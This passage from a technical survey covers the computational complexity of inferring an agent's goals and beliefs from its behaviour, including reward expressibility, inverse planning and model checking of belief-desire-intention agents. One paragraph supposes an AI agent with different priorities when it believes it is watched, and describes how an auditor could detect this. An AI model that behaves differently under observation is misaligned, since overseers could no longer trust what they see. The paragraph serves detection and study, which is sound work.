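- A partial ordering of policies, such as "the first is better than the second, and the third and fourth are equally good".
- A partial ordering of trajectories, which are particular sequences of states and actions. This can express a preference for reaching a goal safely within thirty steps over reaching a halfway point within twenty.

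For each type, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express. One is to always move in the same direction. A smaller version has a cart that travels along stretch 1 of a road, then stretch 2, then stretch 1 again, and so on. On each stretch it can keep left (L) or right (R), and the acceptable policies are the two that stay on one side, LL and RR. Whatever the rewards are,

$$V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL),$$

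because each side of the equation includes keeping left once and keeping right once on each stretch. If LL and RR both beat LR and RL, the left side would be larger. So no Markov reward can express "always keep to the same side".

Abel and colleagues' algorithm finds this out automatically, or builds a reward if there is one:

1. List the "fringe", meaning all unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
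2. For every policy on either list, calculate how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same total, and every fringe policy to have a total at least $\varepsilon$ lower.
4. Use linear programming to maximise $\varepsilon$. If it is positive, return the rewards. Otherwise, report that none exist.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the cart's visits to stretch 1 have a total weight of 5.26 and its visits to stretch 2 a weight of 4.74. Let $u$ be how much more keeping left pays than keeping right on stretch 1, and $w$ the same for stretch 2. The fringe is LR and RL, so the conditions are

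$$5.26u + 4.74w = 0, \qquad 4.74w \ge \varepsilon, \qquad 5.26u \ge \varepsilon.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $0 \ge 2\varepsilon$, so the algorithm reports failure. If the task is instead to keep left on stretch 1 and do anything on stretch 2, the acceptable policies are LL and LR. The conditions become $w = 0$ and $5.26u \ge \varepsilon$. With rewards between −1 and 1, the algorithm returns a reward of 1 for keeping left on stretch 1, −1 for keeping right there, and equal rewards for both sides on stretch 2.

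Considering only the fringe policies is enough because we can turn any policy into an optimal one by improving it one state at a time. If an unacceptable policy did at least as well as the acceptable ones, some series of these improvements would pass through a fringe policy that also did at least as well, which step 3 rules out.

Sometimes an even quicker test works. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies can be the full set of optimal policies for some reward only if it contains every combination of the actions its policies take in each state. LL and RR together use both sides on both stretches, so any reward that makes them both optimal must make LR and RL optimal too.

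Abel and colleagues also give an example in which the acceptable and unacceptable policies differ only in what the agent does in a state it never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) responds that such policies have the same outcomes, so on its account nobody could prefer one to the other. That objection doesn't apply to the cart, because its four policies all produce different behavior.

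A reward with memory can express the cart's task by giving 1 whenever the cart is on the same side as one step earlier. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) presents an algorithm that searches for goals of this kind. A reward machine is a finite-state machine whose state records relevant past events and determines the current reward. Given an optimal policy's responses to long enough histories, the algorithm recovers the reward machine or another that can't be distinguished from it using the policy. The algorithm uses a solver for SAT, an NP-complete problem, so it isn't guaranteed to run in polynomial time.

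### What the fast algorithm needs

Abel and colleagues' algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of its input, which must list every state of the environment and every acceptable policy. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so even a simple task can have too many acceptable policies to list.

A shorter description lists the allowed actions in each state. Finding some reward is still easy, because we can assign 0 to allowed actions and −1 to all others. But a designer may want the smallest change to an existing reward that makes every nearly optimal policy avoid the forbidden actions. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) proved that finding even an approximately smallest change is NP-hard. The designer only needs to encourage one acceptable policy, but there may be exponentially many.

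The rewards also need to be free to take any value. Abel and colleagues showed that if each reward must be 0 or 1, it is NP-hard to decide whether any reward fits a list of comparisons between policies, even though such a goal is only a set of good outcomes. Their proof uses comparisons to make one outcome worth 0 and another worth 1. It then requires a policy that leads to outcome $X$ or outcome $Y$ with equal probability to do better than the first outcome and worse than the second. Exactly one of $X$ and $Y$ must then be worth 1, so the pair can represent a yes-or-no variable, and further comparisons can encode a logic puzzle. If rewards could be fractions, $X$ and $Y$ could both be worth a half and the encoding would fail.

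The system also has to see the whole state. If part of the state is hidden, each comparison with a rival policy is still linear in the rewards, but the single-step test no longer covers all the rivals. For tasks with a polynomial number of steps, finding a reward from a family defined by linear inequalities is then PSPACE-complete. This is an inference from the results on checking. If the family contains only one reward, finding is the same as checking. If it contains more, an algorithm can check each candidate with reasonably short numbers in turn, using polynomial memory.

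Finally, the observer has to know the complete policy. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) shows that learning it can take many samples even when the goal is very simple. In the case behind its theorem, an agent chooses once between two buttons, and the reward depends only on which button it presses, not on the state. If an optimal agent presses the first button in every state, it may prefer that button. If it presses the second in even one state and the first elsewhere, it must be indifferent. An observer trying to tell these cases apart may have to see the agent's choice in every state, and faster computers would not reduce the number of observations needed.

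### Several goals at once

One way to describe a system with competing goals is to give it several rewards and a minimum total for each. Miura (2023) showed in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that this can express tasks that a single reward can't. For the cart, let one reward be 0.9 for keeping left on stretch 1 and −1 for keeping left on stretch 2, and let a second reward be the negative of the first. LL and RR total zero on both rewards, while LR and RL each total about −4.7 on one of them. Requiring a total of at least −1 on each reward therefore accepts exactly the right policies.

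But Miura proved that, with enough scores, this method can separate any set of deterministic policies from the rest, provided that no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one. As with unrestricted interpretations, everything passes, so the question is informative only if we limit the number of scores. Miura did not determine the problem's complexity.

Economists have answered a similar question about choices from menus. If a customer chooses chicken when steak is also available, we record that chicken ranks above steak. A single ranking explains all the choices if and only if these records never form a cycle, which an algorithm can check in polynomial time. *The computational complexity of boundedly rational choice behavior* (Demuynck, 2010) describes a customer who fails this test. He orders chicken from a menu of chicken and steak tartare, but orders steak tartare when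 frog's legs are added to the menu. His choices may still be sensible, because frog's legs suggest a skilled chef, and steak tartare needs one.

Two rankings, one for good restaurants and one for others, explain both choices. In general, we can ask for the smallest number of rankings such that every choice is the best available option according to at least one of them. *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2007; revised version published in 2010) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given number of rankings is enough.

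The proof is easiest to see with the exam-scheduling problem. Each exam becomes a dish and gets its own menu, which contains that exam, every exam that clashes with it, and a filler dish that appears on no other menu. The customer always picks the exam the menu was made for. If maths and physics clash, the customer picks maths over physics from one menu and physics over maths from another, so no single ranking explains both choices. Exams that don't clash can share a ranking. Ten rankings are therefore enough to explain the customer's choices exactly when ten time slots are enough to schedule the exams.

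This leaves open the case of two rankings, because deciding whether exams fit into two slots is easy. Demuynck used a different reduction to show that the problem is already NP-complete with two rankings. The problem looks easier if the input lists a choice from every possible menu, but only because the input is then so long, with more than 32,000 menus for fifteen dishes.

The same difficulty applies to rewards, which follows if we treat each menu as a state and each dish as an outcome with its own reward. It is then NP-complete to decide whether two reward functions are enough to make every choice the only best one under at least one of them. So for a system that sees everything, finding two goals can be hard even though finding one is easy.

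The hard part is working out which goal was active for each choice. Suppose an AI agent has one set of priorities when it thinks people are watching and another when it doesn't. If an auditor can tell when the agent thinks it is being watched, they can sort its choices into two groups and test in polynomial time whether each group fits a single goal.

### When the beliefs are unknown too

So far, the observer has known what the system believes about its environment. To see why this matters, suppose the mower works in a second garden, where the sharpener is broken and a blunt blade stays blunt. It still tries to sharpen the blade. If it knows about the fault, the attempt adds the inequality $d \ge c$, which means that the reward for sharpening must be at least as high as the reward for mowing with a blunt blade. This rules out the earlier rewards, which were −3 for sharpening and 4 for mowing.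 But if it doesn't know about the fault, its behavior still fits the original goal.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) studies a problem of this kind, in which the observer doesn't know how accurate the agent's observations are. The tiger machine shows what can happen. Earlier, we held the accuracy of listening at 85% and varied the penalty for meeting the tiger. If we vary both and keep the other rewards and the discount factor the same, the machine is optimal for these combinations:

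| Accuracy the machine is supposed to believe in | Penalties that make it optimal |
|---|---|
| 70% | About 17 to 31 |
| 80% | About 23 to 69 |
| 85% | About 29 to 123 |
| 90% | About 41 to 281 |

A machine that believes its hearing is reliable and is very averse to the tiger behaves just like one that believes its hearing is less reliable and is less averse to the tiger. The ranges of aversion that fit the behavior at believed reliabilities of 70% and 90% don't overlap, so an observer who is wrong about the machine's beliefs can be certain of the wrong goal.

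The search also becomes harder mathematically. If $q$ is the accuracy and $x$ the penalty, the expected immediate reward for opening a door at a lead of two is

$$\frac{10q^2 - x(1-q)^2}{q^2 + (1-q)^2}.$$

For a known $q$ this is linear in $x$, but with both unknown it contains products of unknowns, and linear programming no longer applies.

The general problem has the same form. Suppose we allow a fixed number of hidden states and ask whether a deterministic machine is optimal over a fixed number of steps. The unknowns are the probabilities $\kappa$, the beliefs $\psi$ and the rewards $r$. Multiplying out the fraction in Biehl and Virgo's Bayesian condition gives one polynomial equation for each combination of a hidden state and a move the machine can make. With two hidden states, the tiger machine has 40 unknowns and 20 of these equations. The expected reward of any policy is a sum of products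 of unknowns. Over three steps there are 2,187 deterministic policies to compare, so optimality adds a finite list of polynomial inequalities.

Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can always decide whether such a list has a solution in real numbers. The joint search is therefore decidable in principle when the number of hidden states and the number of steps are fixed. This is an inference, not a published result about interpretations. Known general methods can take exponential time in the number of unknowns. The inference doesn't extend to endless tasks, because a family may contain just one interpretation, and checking that one can be undecidable.

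### How small can an interpretation be?

If we allow as many hidden states as the machine has states, every deterministic machine passes, because the hidden state can copy the machine's own. An interpretation is informative only if it uses fewer hidden states than that. The useful question is therefore what the smallest number of hidden states is that makes the machine's policy the only optimal one.

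For the tiger machine, the minimum number of hidden states is two. The tiger story uses two, while the machine itself has five states. With only one hidden state, there would be nothing to learn from the inputs, so the same action would always be best. But the machine uses three different actions.

In general, finding the smallest number is related to a problem called nonnegative matrix factorisation. This problem asks whether a table of nonnegative numbers is the product of two smaller nonnegative tables. Suppose that we know what a system predicts in each of its internal states. The probability that it gives to input $i$ in state $m$ is

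$$\Pr(i \mid m) = \sum_h \psi(h \mid m)\,\Pr(i \mid h),$$

so the table of predictions is the product of a table of beliefs and a table describing the hidden states. Using fewer hidden states means using smaller tables.

Consider a system with four internal states that predicts which of four lights will flash next. In each state, it expects one of two lights with equal probability:

| Internal state | Light 1 | Light 2 | Light 3 | Light 4 |
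|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| B | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| C | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| D | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Rows A and D add up to the same totals as rows B and C, so three hidden states would be enough if probabilities could be negative. They can't be, so the system needs four. In state A, it must give some probability to a hidden state that can produce light 2. The same is true of state B and light 1, state C and light 4, and state D and light 3. These four hidden states must all be different. If one hidden state served for both A and C, for instance, it could produce light 4, which the system considers impossible in state A.

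Nonnegative matrix factorisation is NP-hard when the permitted number of hidden states is part of the input. From this we can infer that finding the beliefs and hidden states behind a given set of predictions is also NP-hard, even if we ignore the goal. But a machine's table normally lists only its response to each input, not its predictions. The observer can then choose the predictions as well, which might make the search easier or harder.

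If the family contains only interpretations short enough to write down, with rewards and probabilities given as fractions of limited length, and the task has a polynomial number of steps, an algorithm can try every interpretation and check each one in polynomial memory. This puts the joint search in PSPACE, which is an upper limit on its difficulty.

The limit is lower for some restricted tasks. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) shows that, over a limited number of steps, deciding whether a policy can reach a given total is NP-complete in certain tasks where the agent sees the true state only some of the time. The paper also reports that the problem is in NP when a task's dynamics are deterministic. In these cases, if a better rival policy exists, there is a short proof that it does. The joint search is then the problem of deciding whether there is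 an interpretation that no rival policy can beat, which is in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

Both upper limits are inferences. No published paper seems to classify the complexity of the joint search, or to show that it is hard when only the interpretation's size is restricted.

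## Inferring the most probable goal from observed behaviour

An observer usually has a record of only some of a system's actions, not its complete policy. Many goals may fit a short record, and the system's real goal may not fit exactly if the system made a mistake. Bayesian inverse planning deals with both problems by looking for the most probable goal, not one that makes every action optimal.

The method needs a prior probability for each goal and a model of how likely a system with that goal is to take each action. Suppose the observer sees the system take actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$ in states $s_1,\dots,s_T$. The probability of goal $g$ is then

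$$\Pr(g \mid s_{1:T},a_{1:T}) \;\propto\; \Pr(g)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(a_t \mid s_t,g),$$

where $\propto$ means that we scale the results so that they add up to 1 over all goals.

For example, a delivery robot on a grid is heading for one of three rooms. Room A is two squares north of the robot, room B is two squares north and two east, and room C is two squares east. The observer considers the rooms equally likely. The observer also assumes that at each step the robot follows a shortest route with 90% probability, choosing evenly if two directions are equally good, and otherwise moves in one of the remaining directions at random. The robot goes north and then east.

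| Room | Chance of the first step, north | Probability after one step | Chance of the second step, east | Probability after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 65% | 0.033 | 12% |
| B | 0.45 | 33% | 0.45 | 82% |
| C | 0.033 | 2% | 0.45 | 6% |

The best guess is room A after one step and room B after two. *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, 2010) describes experiments in which people watched a figure move through a maze with three possible goals. Both the people and a model of this kind favoured one goal at first and a different one later. The model never rules a goal out completely, because every step has some chance of being a mistake.

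### Several goals at once

The robot had one goal, but people often pursue several. In Blokpoel's example, a mother hears her son's stomach rumble, then sees him reject a sour apple and eat a candy bar. She concludes that he was a little hungry and wanted something sweet. If hunger has three levels and he either wants something sweet or doesn't, she has six combinations to consider.

*A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues, 2013) studies how the difficulty of inferring goals grows with the number of goals. The paper represents the observer's knowledge as a Bayesian network, a set of variables with a rule for how the probability of each depends on some of the others. The network has a state variable and an action variable for each time step, and a separate group of goal variables. Each action depends on the current state and the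 goals, and each new state depends on the previous state and action. The observer sees all the states and actions and has to find the most probable combination of goals.

Inferring the most probable goal from observed behaviour is NP-hard. In Blokpoel's 2010 proof, each goal variable represents a yes-or-no variable in a logic puzzle, and each of the puzzle's conditions becomes an action that the agent takes only if its goals satisfy the condition. The observer sees the agent take all of these actions, so any combination of goals that could explain them solves the puzzle.

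Parameterised complexity can show which features of the input cause the difficulty. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, summarise the results of the 2013 paper:

| What we assume to be small | Fixed-parameter tractable? |
|---|---|
| The number of observed actions, options per action and goal variables | No |
| The number of observed actions, options per action and values per goal variable | No |
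| The number of goal variables and values per goal variable | Yes |
| The number of values per goal variable, if one explanation is also very probable | Yes |

The third row is the easiest to understand, because an algorithm can simply try every combination. Ten goal variables with three values each give 59,049 combinations. Forty give about 12 billion billion, which would take about 385 years at a billion a second. (Blokpoel's thesis had concluded that a small number of goal variables was enough, but the later result also limits the number of values each can take.)

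Having few actions to explain doesn't make the problem easy, as two examples show. Suppose an organiser can either book a restaurant or not, and we see only that she booked it. If she books only when her forty yes-or-no goals satisfy all the conditions of a logic puzzle, explaining the booking means solving the puzzle. Or suppose she has only ten goal variables, each naming a member of a 10,000-person club she wants to invite, and she books only if all ten people know each other. Explaining the booking then means solving the club problem, which is W[1]-hard. Both examples assume that a short rule gives the probability of the action. If the input were instead a table listing that probability for every combination of goals, it would be so long that checking every combination would take time roughly proportional to its length.

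A long record of observed actions doesn't guarantee an easy search for the most probable goal. Blokpoel points out that one can lengthen the record with any number of actions unrelated to the goals.

Zeppi and Blokpoel interpret the last row of the table as a limit on how ambiguous the behaviour is. This can't be quite right, because unambiguous behaviour can still be hard to explain. If a logic puzzle has exactly one solution, the matching behaviour has only one possible explanation, which has probability 1 given the behaviour. Yet Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed in the 1980s that a fast method for solving such puzzles would let randomised algorithms solve every problem in NP quickly.

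The result does make sense if $p$ is the probability, calculated before observing the behaviour, that the system has these goals *and* behaves in this way. An algorithm can then fill in the goal variables one at a time and drop every partial combination whose probability is below $p$. At most $1/p$ combinations remain after each stage, or five if $p$ is 0.2. But this helps only an observer who already expected something like the right answer. With forty three-valued goal variables and no prior expectations, every full combination starts with a probability of about one in 12 billion billion, so $1/p$ is too large to limit the search usefully.

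*Intentional communication* applies the same kind of analysis to an observer who wants to infer only some of a person's goals, such as what someone pointing at a blackboard is trying to tell the class. The observer has to add up the probabilities over every combination of the other goals the person may have, so the problem can be hard even if there are few messages to choose from. It can also be hard to choose actions that lead an observer to the right conclusion. Even with few goals, this problem is not fixed-parameter tractable unless the sequence of actions is also short. According to the paper, its positive results depend heavily on the observer seeing every relevant state and action.

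People nevertheless work out each other's goals in seconds. The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki has suggested that imitation, teaching and social norms make people similar enough to understand each other easily. Zeppi and Blokpoel found that this is only a partial explanation. Culture might limit how many goals people pursue at once or make their actions less ambiguous, but every known tractability result also requires that each goal have few possible values, and no known cultural process ensures that.

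The problem is much easier if the system has only one goal at a time. Blokpoel showed that this is true even if the goal can change between steps or serves a larger goal. An algorithm can then go through the record of behaviour once, keeping only the best explanation so far for each goal the system might have at that step.

### Considering fewer goals

Practical systems for inferring goals often run quickly, partly because they assume that the agent plans only a few steps ahead rather than optimally. Checking whether an action is optimal can require solving the whole task, as with the machine that walks away from the tiger for a payment. Simulating an agent that plans only a few steps ahead avoids much of this work, since it takes only about as much computation as the agent used.

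*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a system built on this assumption. The system keeps a limited number of guesses, each consisting of a goal and the beginning of a plan. When the agent acts, the system extends only those plans that have run out or no longer match what happened. It then gives more weight to guesses that predicted the agent's behaviour, drops unlikely ones, and sometimes tries a new goal or plan. This kind of method, called a particle filter, gives an approximate answer, because the exact one requires adding up the probabilities of every series of plans the agent might have made.

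The system can also recognise a goal that the agent fails to reach. In one example, an agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its only key on the nearest door, not realising that it needs two more keys from elsewhere, and gets stuck. The system still identifies the blue gem as the goal. An older approach, plan recognition as planning, uses an ordinary planning program to find the most efficient way to reach each goal. A goal becomes less likely the further the observed actions fall short of that efficiency. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such methods assume the goal is still within reach, so they can't explain irreversible mistakes.

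*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) calculates that the time needed to consider every goal is proportional to $G \times B \times T$, where $G$ is the number of possible goals, $B$ is the planning budget in search steps per action, and $T$ is the number of observed actions. For 800 goals, a budget of 100 and 20 actions, that is 1.6 million search steps, which is very little work for a computer.

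This is consistent with the NP-hardness result. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of possible goals, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of goal variables. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge this and address it by considering only goals that the situation suggests.

One test of this idea used a game in which a player stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and an observer guesses the word. There were between 145 and 807 possible words, depending on the blocks. The program suggests words that would complete what is already on the table, then checks whether the player's moves make sense for each one. If the stack reads "ink", for example, it may suggest "pink". If the player then puts a *t* on top of the *p*, "pink" becomes unlikely, because the player would have to move the *t* again to reach the *p*.

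The researchers compared the program's guesses with those of 100 people, using a measure of overlap that equals 1 for identical guesses. The program scored between 0.33 and 0.36, and did best when it kept only two guesses at a time. The exact method, which considers every word, scored 0.31, and auto-complete without any reasoning about plans scored between 0.30 and 0.32. These differences are small, and the researchers had tuned the program's settings to match people's answers. But the program was about as accurate as the exact method while considering far fewer words.

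The speed of this kind of search depends on how good the program's suggested goals are. The search assigns no probability to a goal that the program never suggests, however well that goal fits the observed behaviour, so it can find a goal but can't rule out the others.

An observer who doesn't know the agent's beliefs has more possibilities to consider. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses a game in which a player looks for a gem and may need keys hidden in closed boxes, so the observer also has to infer what the player thinks is in each box. A language model translates statements about the player's beliefs into logic, and inverse planning then measures how well they fit the player's moves. With four gems and five boxes that could each hold one of three things, there are 972 combinations of a goal and definite beliefs, and each extra box triples that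 number.

### Agents and devices

Inverse planning always returns a most probable goal, even for a falling stone. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, wanted a method that could also conclude that a system is better described without one. They compare two kinds of description. A "device" is a rule that links inputs directly to outputs, while an "agent" is something that tries to achieve a goal and sometimes makes mistakes. Let $M_d$ be the average probability that the devices on a list give to the observed actions, weighted by their prior probabilities, and let $M_g$ be the same for a list of agents. If both kinds of description are equally likely to begin with, then

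$$\Pr(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. There were four possible agents, one for each balloon. A device chose its next move based on its last move and what was directly in front of it. In the table, each score is minus the natural logarithm of $M_d$ or $M_g$, so a lower score means a better prediction, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

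| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then changed to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

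The method tolerates considerable inefficiency, since the triangle that took almost twice as many steps as necessary still counts as an agent. The change of balloon counts as agent-like only because the method allows occasional changes of goal. Without that allowance, the agent score rises to 92.1 and the device description fits better. For the random moves, guessing each direction with equal probability would score 138.6, so neither description helps to predict them.

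The calculations are fast. For the agents, the program works out the best moves towards each balloon once, then takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of steps. It doesn't need to list the deterministic devices, of which there are about 280 trillion, because what a device does in one situation is independent of what it does in another. It only needs to count how often each move followed each of 24 situations. A huge number of hypotheses is therefore not always a problem, though it was for combinations of goals, because the goals jointly determined each action.

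Orseau and colleagues also considered using every possible program as a device, treating shorter programs as more likely. But a device can contain a general planning program, so describing an agent as a device takes only a fixed number of extra bits. Penalising slow programs avoids this but creates the opposite problem. The penalty counts devices' computing time but not agents' planning time, so everything may look like an agent. To correct this, they suggest treating complicated goals as less likely.

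Simon McGregor, who also worked on the 2018 paper, and colleagues object that the method assumes we already have well-defined classes of agents and non-agents. In their own framework, every system can be interpreted as an agent, and they stress that a mechanical and a goal-based description are two explanations of the same system, not rival hypotheses. The tiger machine, for example, is both a ten-line table and an optimal player of the tiger task.

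The objection is correct that 92% is not the chance that a system really lacks a goal. Orseau and colleagues largely agree. They say that every physical system can be described either as having a goal or as lacking one, and that the probability is subjective. Their method shows which of two lists of descriptions better predicts a record of behaviour, and the result depends on what the lists contain. If "keep walking around the block" were one of the listed goals, the triangle running in circles might well count as an agent.

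### Inferring any process from behaviour

Cognitive scientists face a more general version of this problem, because they try to work out what process produces a person's behaviour, whether or not it involves goals. Rich, de Haan and colleagues proved in *How hard is cognitive science?* (2021) that this is hard even with perfect data.

In this formal model, a scientist has an error-free record of situations and what a person did in each. The scientist can look for a functional explanation, which gives the set of things the person might do in every situation, or an algorithmic explanation, which also gives the steps by which the person arrives at one of them. Either kind fits the record if it allows everything the person did in each situation. Background assumptions limit which explanations are acceptable, and the explanation must be written in some scientific language, possibly with a maximum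 length. The task is to find an acceptable explanation that fits, or to report that there is none.

The results are the same at both levels. They hold even if the language can describe only processes that run in polynomial time:

| Maximum length of the explanation | Can an algorithm always do the task? | Can it do so in polynomial time? | Is a proposed explanation quick to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
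| None | No | No | No |
| Fixed in advance | Yes | No | Yes |

If explanations have no maximum length, an algorithm searching for one may never reach a point where it can stop and conclude that none exists. For example, each situation could be a computer program, and a valid explanation could have to include a complete record of that program running until it stops. Such a record can be checked line by line, but deciding whether one exists is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. With a maximum length, the number of explanations to try is finite but may be exponential. The claim that no algorithm can do this search in polynomial time depends on P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, explanations that can be checked quickly can also be found quickly.

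These negative results apply only to some scientific languages. If the language lets the scientist write "anyone might do anything in any situation", that sentence fits every record. As with goals, the task becomes difficult only when we restrict which explanations count, but even natural restrictions can be enough. For example, E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any finite-state machine with at most a given number of states fits a finite record of inputs and outputs.

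Rich and colleagues add that accepting explanations that fit only half of the data doesn't make the search tractable. They conclude that no fixed procedure can efficiently replace scientific judgement and recommend that scientists try many approaches. A scientist who finds a good explanation can still recognise it.

Explanations in terms of goals may not even be quick to check. A quick check requires working out in polynomial time what an explanation allows in each situation. "She is doing whatever best achieves this goal" is a short explanation, but working out what it allows means finding the best action, which is PSPACE-hard for some partly observed tasks.

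## Verifying beliefs and goals in a program

Some programs have beliefs and goals written into them. A delivery drone's software might store the address where it believes the customer lives and a list of goals it has yet to achieve, so nobody has to infer these from the drone's behaviour. A verifier still has to check whether the program handles them properly, for example whether it ever gives up a delivery it still believes it has to make. Model checking can do this with an algorithm that tests a finite description of a system against a formula about what the system always does, eventually does, knows or intends.

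### A small example

Suppose the drone's software has four states and starts in the first.

| State | Stored goal | Stored belief | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flying to the customer | Deliver | Not delivered | 1, 2 or 4 |
| 2. Parcel released | Deliver | Delivered | 3 |
| 3. Flying home | None | Delivered | 3 |
| 4. Flying home on a low battery | None | Not delivered | 4 |

Let $G$ mean "it has the goal of delivering" and $B$ mean "it believes it has delivered". We want to check the formula

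$$\mathrm{AG}\,\big(G \rightarrow \mathrm{AX}\,(G \lor B)\big),$$

where AG means "in every state the system can reach" and AX means "in every possible next state". In words, whenever the drone has the goal, it will next either still have the goal or believe it has delivered. The algorithm works outwards from the innermost part:

1. Mark the states where $G$ or $B$ holds, which are 1, 2 and 3.
2. Find the states that lead only to marked states, which are 2 and 3. State 1 can also lead to state 4.
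3. Add the states without the goal, since the formula demands nothing of them. The list is now 2, 3 and 4.
4. Check whether every reachable state is on the list. State 1 isn't, so the formula is false.

The algorithm can also return the move from state 1 to state 4 as a counterexample. The designer may decide that a low battery is a good reason to give up, and add that exception to the formula.

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) logics have operators for time and for mental states. In *A Model-Theoretic Approach to the Verification of Situated Reasoning Systems* (1993), Rao and Georgeff found that verification takes linear time for one such logic and polynomial time for another. A recent example is the logic in Cao's *A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents* (2025), which covers belief, preference and intention. Some programming languages are also built around beliefs and goals,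 and tools exist for checking programs written in them. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) used a tool called MCAPL, which works with many of these languages as long as they have a Java-based interpreter.

Model checking does not test whether the labels in a program are accurate. If a programmer names a variable "goal" but no other part of the program reads it, a drone running the program can still pass every test of how that variable changes. A better test would also change the variable and see whether the drone acts differently.

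### What model checking costs

The drone's formula belongs to computation tree logic (CTL), a branching-time logic that can refer to the different futures possible from each state. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs, and a system satisfies an LTL formula if every run does. For the tiger machine, the CTL statement "it is always possible that a door will be opened later" is true, but the LTL statement "every run eventually opens a door" is false because the noises could alternate between left and right forever.

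When a table lists the states, model checking takes polynomial time for CTL and polynomial space for LTL, as Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues note in *On Computational Tractability for Rational Verification* (2019). LTL is harder because one formula can place many conditions on the same run. For a map of 30 towns, a fairly short LTL formula can describe a route that visits every town exactly once, and deciding whether such a route exists is NP-complete. CTL can easily express that each town is reachable, though possibly by a different route. But the exponential part of LTL's running time depends on the length of the formula, not the size of the table, and most formulas that people want to check are short.

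CTL loses its advantage when a short description generates the states. Stewart reports in *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems* that checking formulas in either logic is PSPACE-complete for 1-safe Petri nets. These are diagrams in which tokens move between places and each place holds at most one token, so $n$ places can generate up to $2^n$ states.

Beliefs and goals can have short descriptions too. *Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing* (2023) represents an agent's beliefs by a list of statements instead of a table of every situation the agent considers possible, and finds that checking is PSPACE-complete. In *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012), checking takes time exponential in the number of agents and goals, but would take polynomial time if the model listed the goals explicitly. This may matter for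 practical tools, since *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) observes that earlier approaches had not specifically discussed agents with many goals.

Formulas in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can describe what agents could do rather than what they will do, such as whether a group has a strategy that guarantees success whatever the others do. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves that no algorithm can always check such formulas if agents see only part of the state but remember everything they have seen. The proof turns any Turing machine into a finite game that a team of agents can keep winning only if the machine never stops. The agents' memories can grow without limit even though the game is finite.

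Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) show in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* that the problem becomes decidable under hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ranked so that each one sees everything the next one sees. It is also decidable if every agent has a fixed amount of memory, because there are then only finitely many strategies to try. Planning in POMDPs is undecidable for a different reason, which depends on probabilities and needs only one agent.

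### Checking whether a program accomplishes a task

Another approach is to check whether the program is guaranteed to accomplish a given task, regardless of its stored goals. In *The computational complexity of agent design problems* (2000), Michael Wooldridge distinguished achievement tasks, where the agent must reach one of a set of goal states, from maintenance tasks, where it must avoid a set of bad states. He proved that deciding whether any agent exists that is guaranteed to succeed is PSPACE-complete for both kinds of task.

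Wooldridge and Dunne later showed how much the problem's complexity depends on the environment. The problem is undecidable if the number of actions is unlimited. With a limit, it is PSPACE-complete if the environment can respond in more than one way to the same action, and NP-complete otherwise. But it can be solved in polynomial time if the environment is bounded and its response depends only on the current state and action.

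Stewart's proof of PSPACE-hardness uses an environment with only three states and two actions. The problem is still hard because the environment's response can depend on everything that has happened so far.

If we already have a program, the question is whether that program is guaranteed to succeed. Stewart reports that this verification problem is PSPACE-complete too. That must include tasks where it is hard even to tell whether the agent has succeeded. If success is quick to recognise and the number of steps is small, one failed run is a short proof of "no", so the problem is in coNP. (This is an inference.)

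A program that is guaranteed to succeed at a task is optimal for it, so the task fits the program as a goal. If the program can fail, the goal might still fit, because perhaps no agent could be guaranteed to succeed. Determining whether any agent could also requires solving Wooldridge's design problem.

### Ascribing beliefs to a program that has none

Most programs don't have a variable labelled "belief". John McCarthy argued in 1979 that ascribing beliefs to them can still be useful, even for someone who has the code. In the 1990s, Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz developed an algorithmic way to do this. They assume that the observer knows the agent's goal, and look for beliefs that would make its actions sensible.

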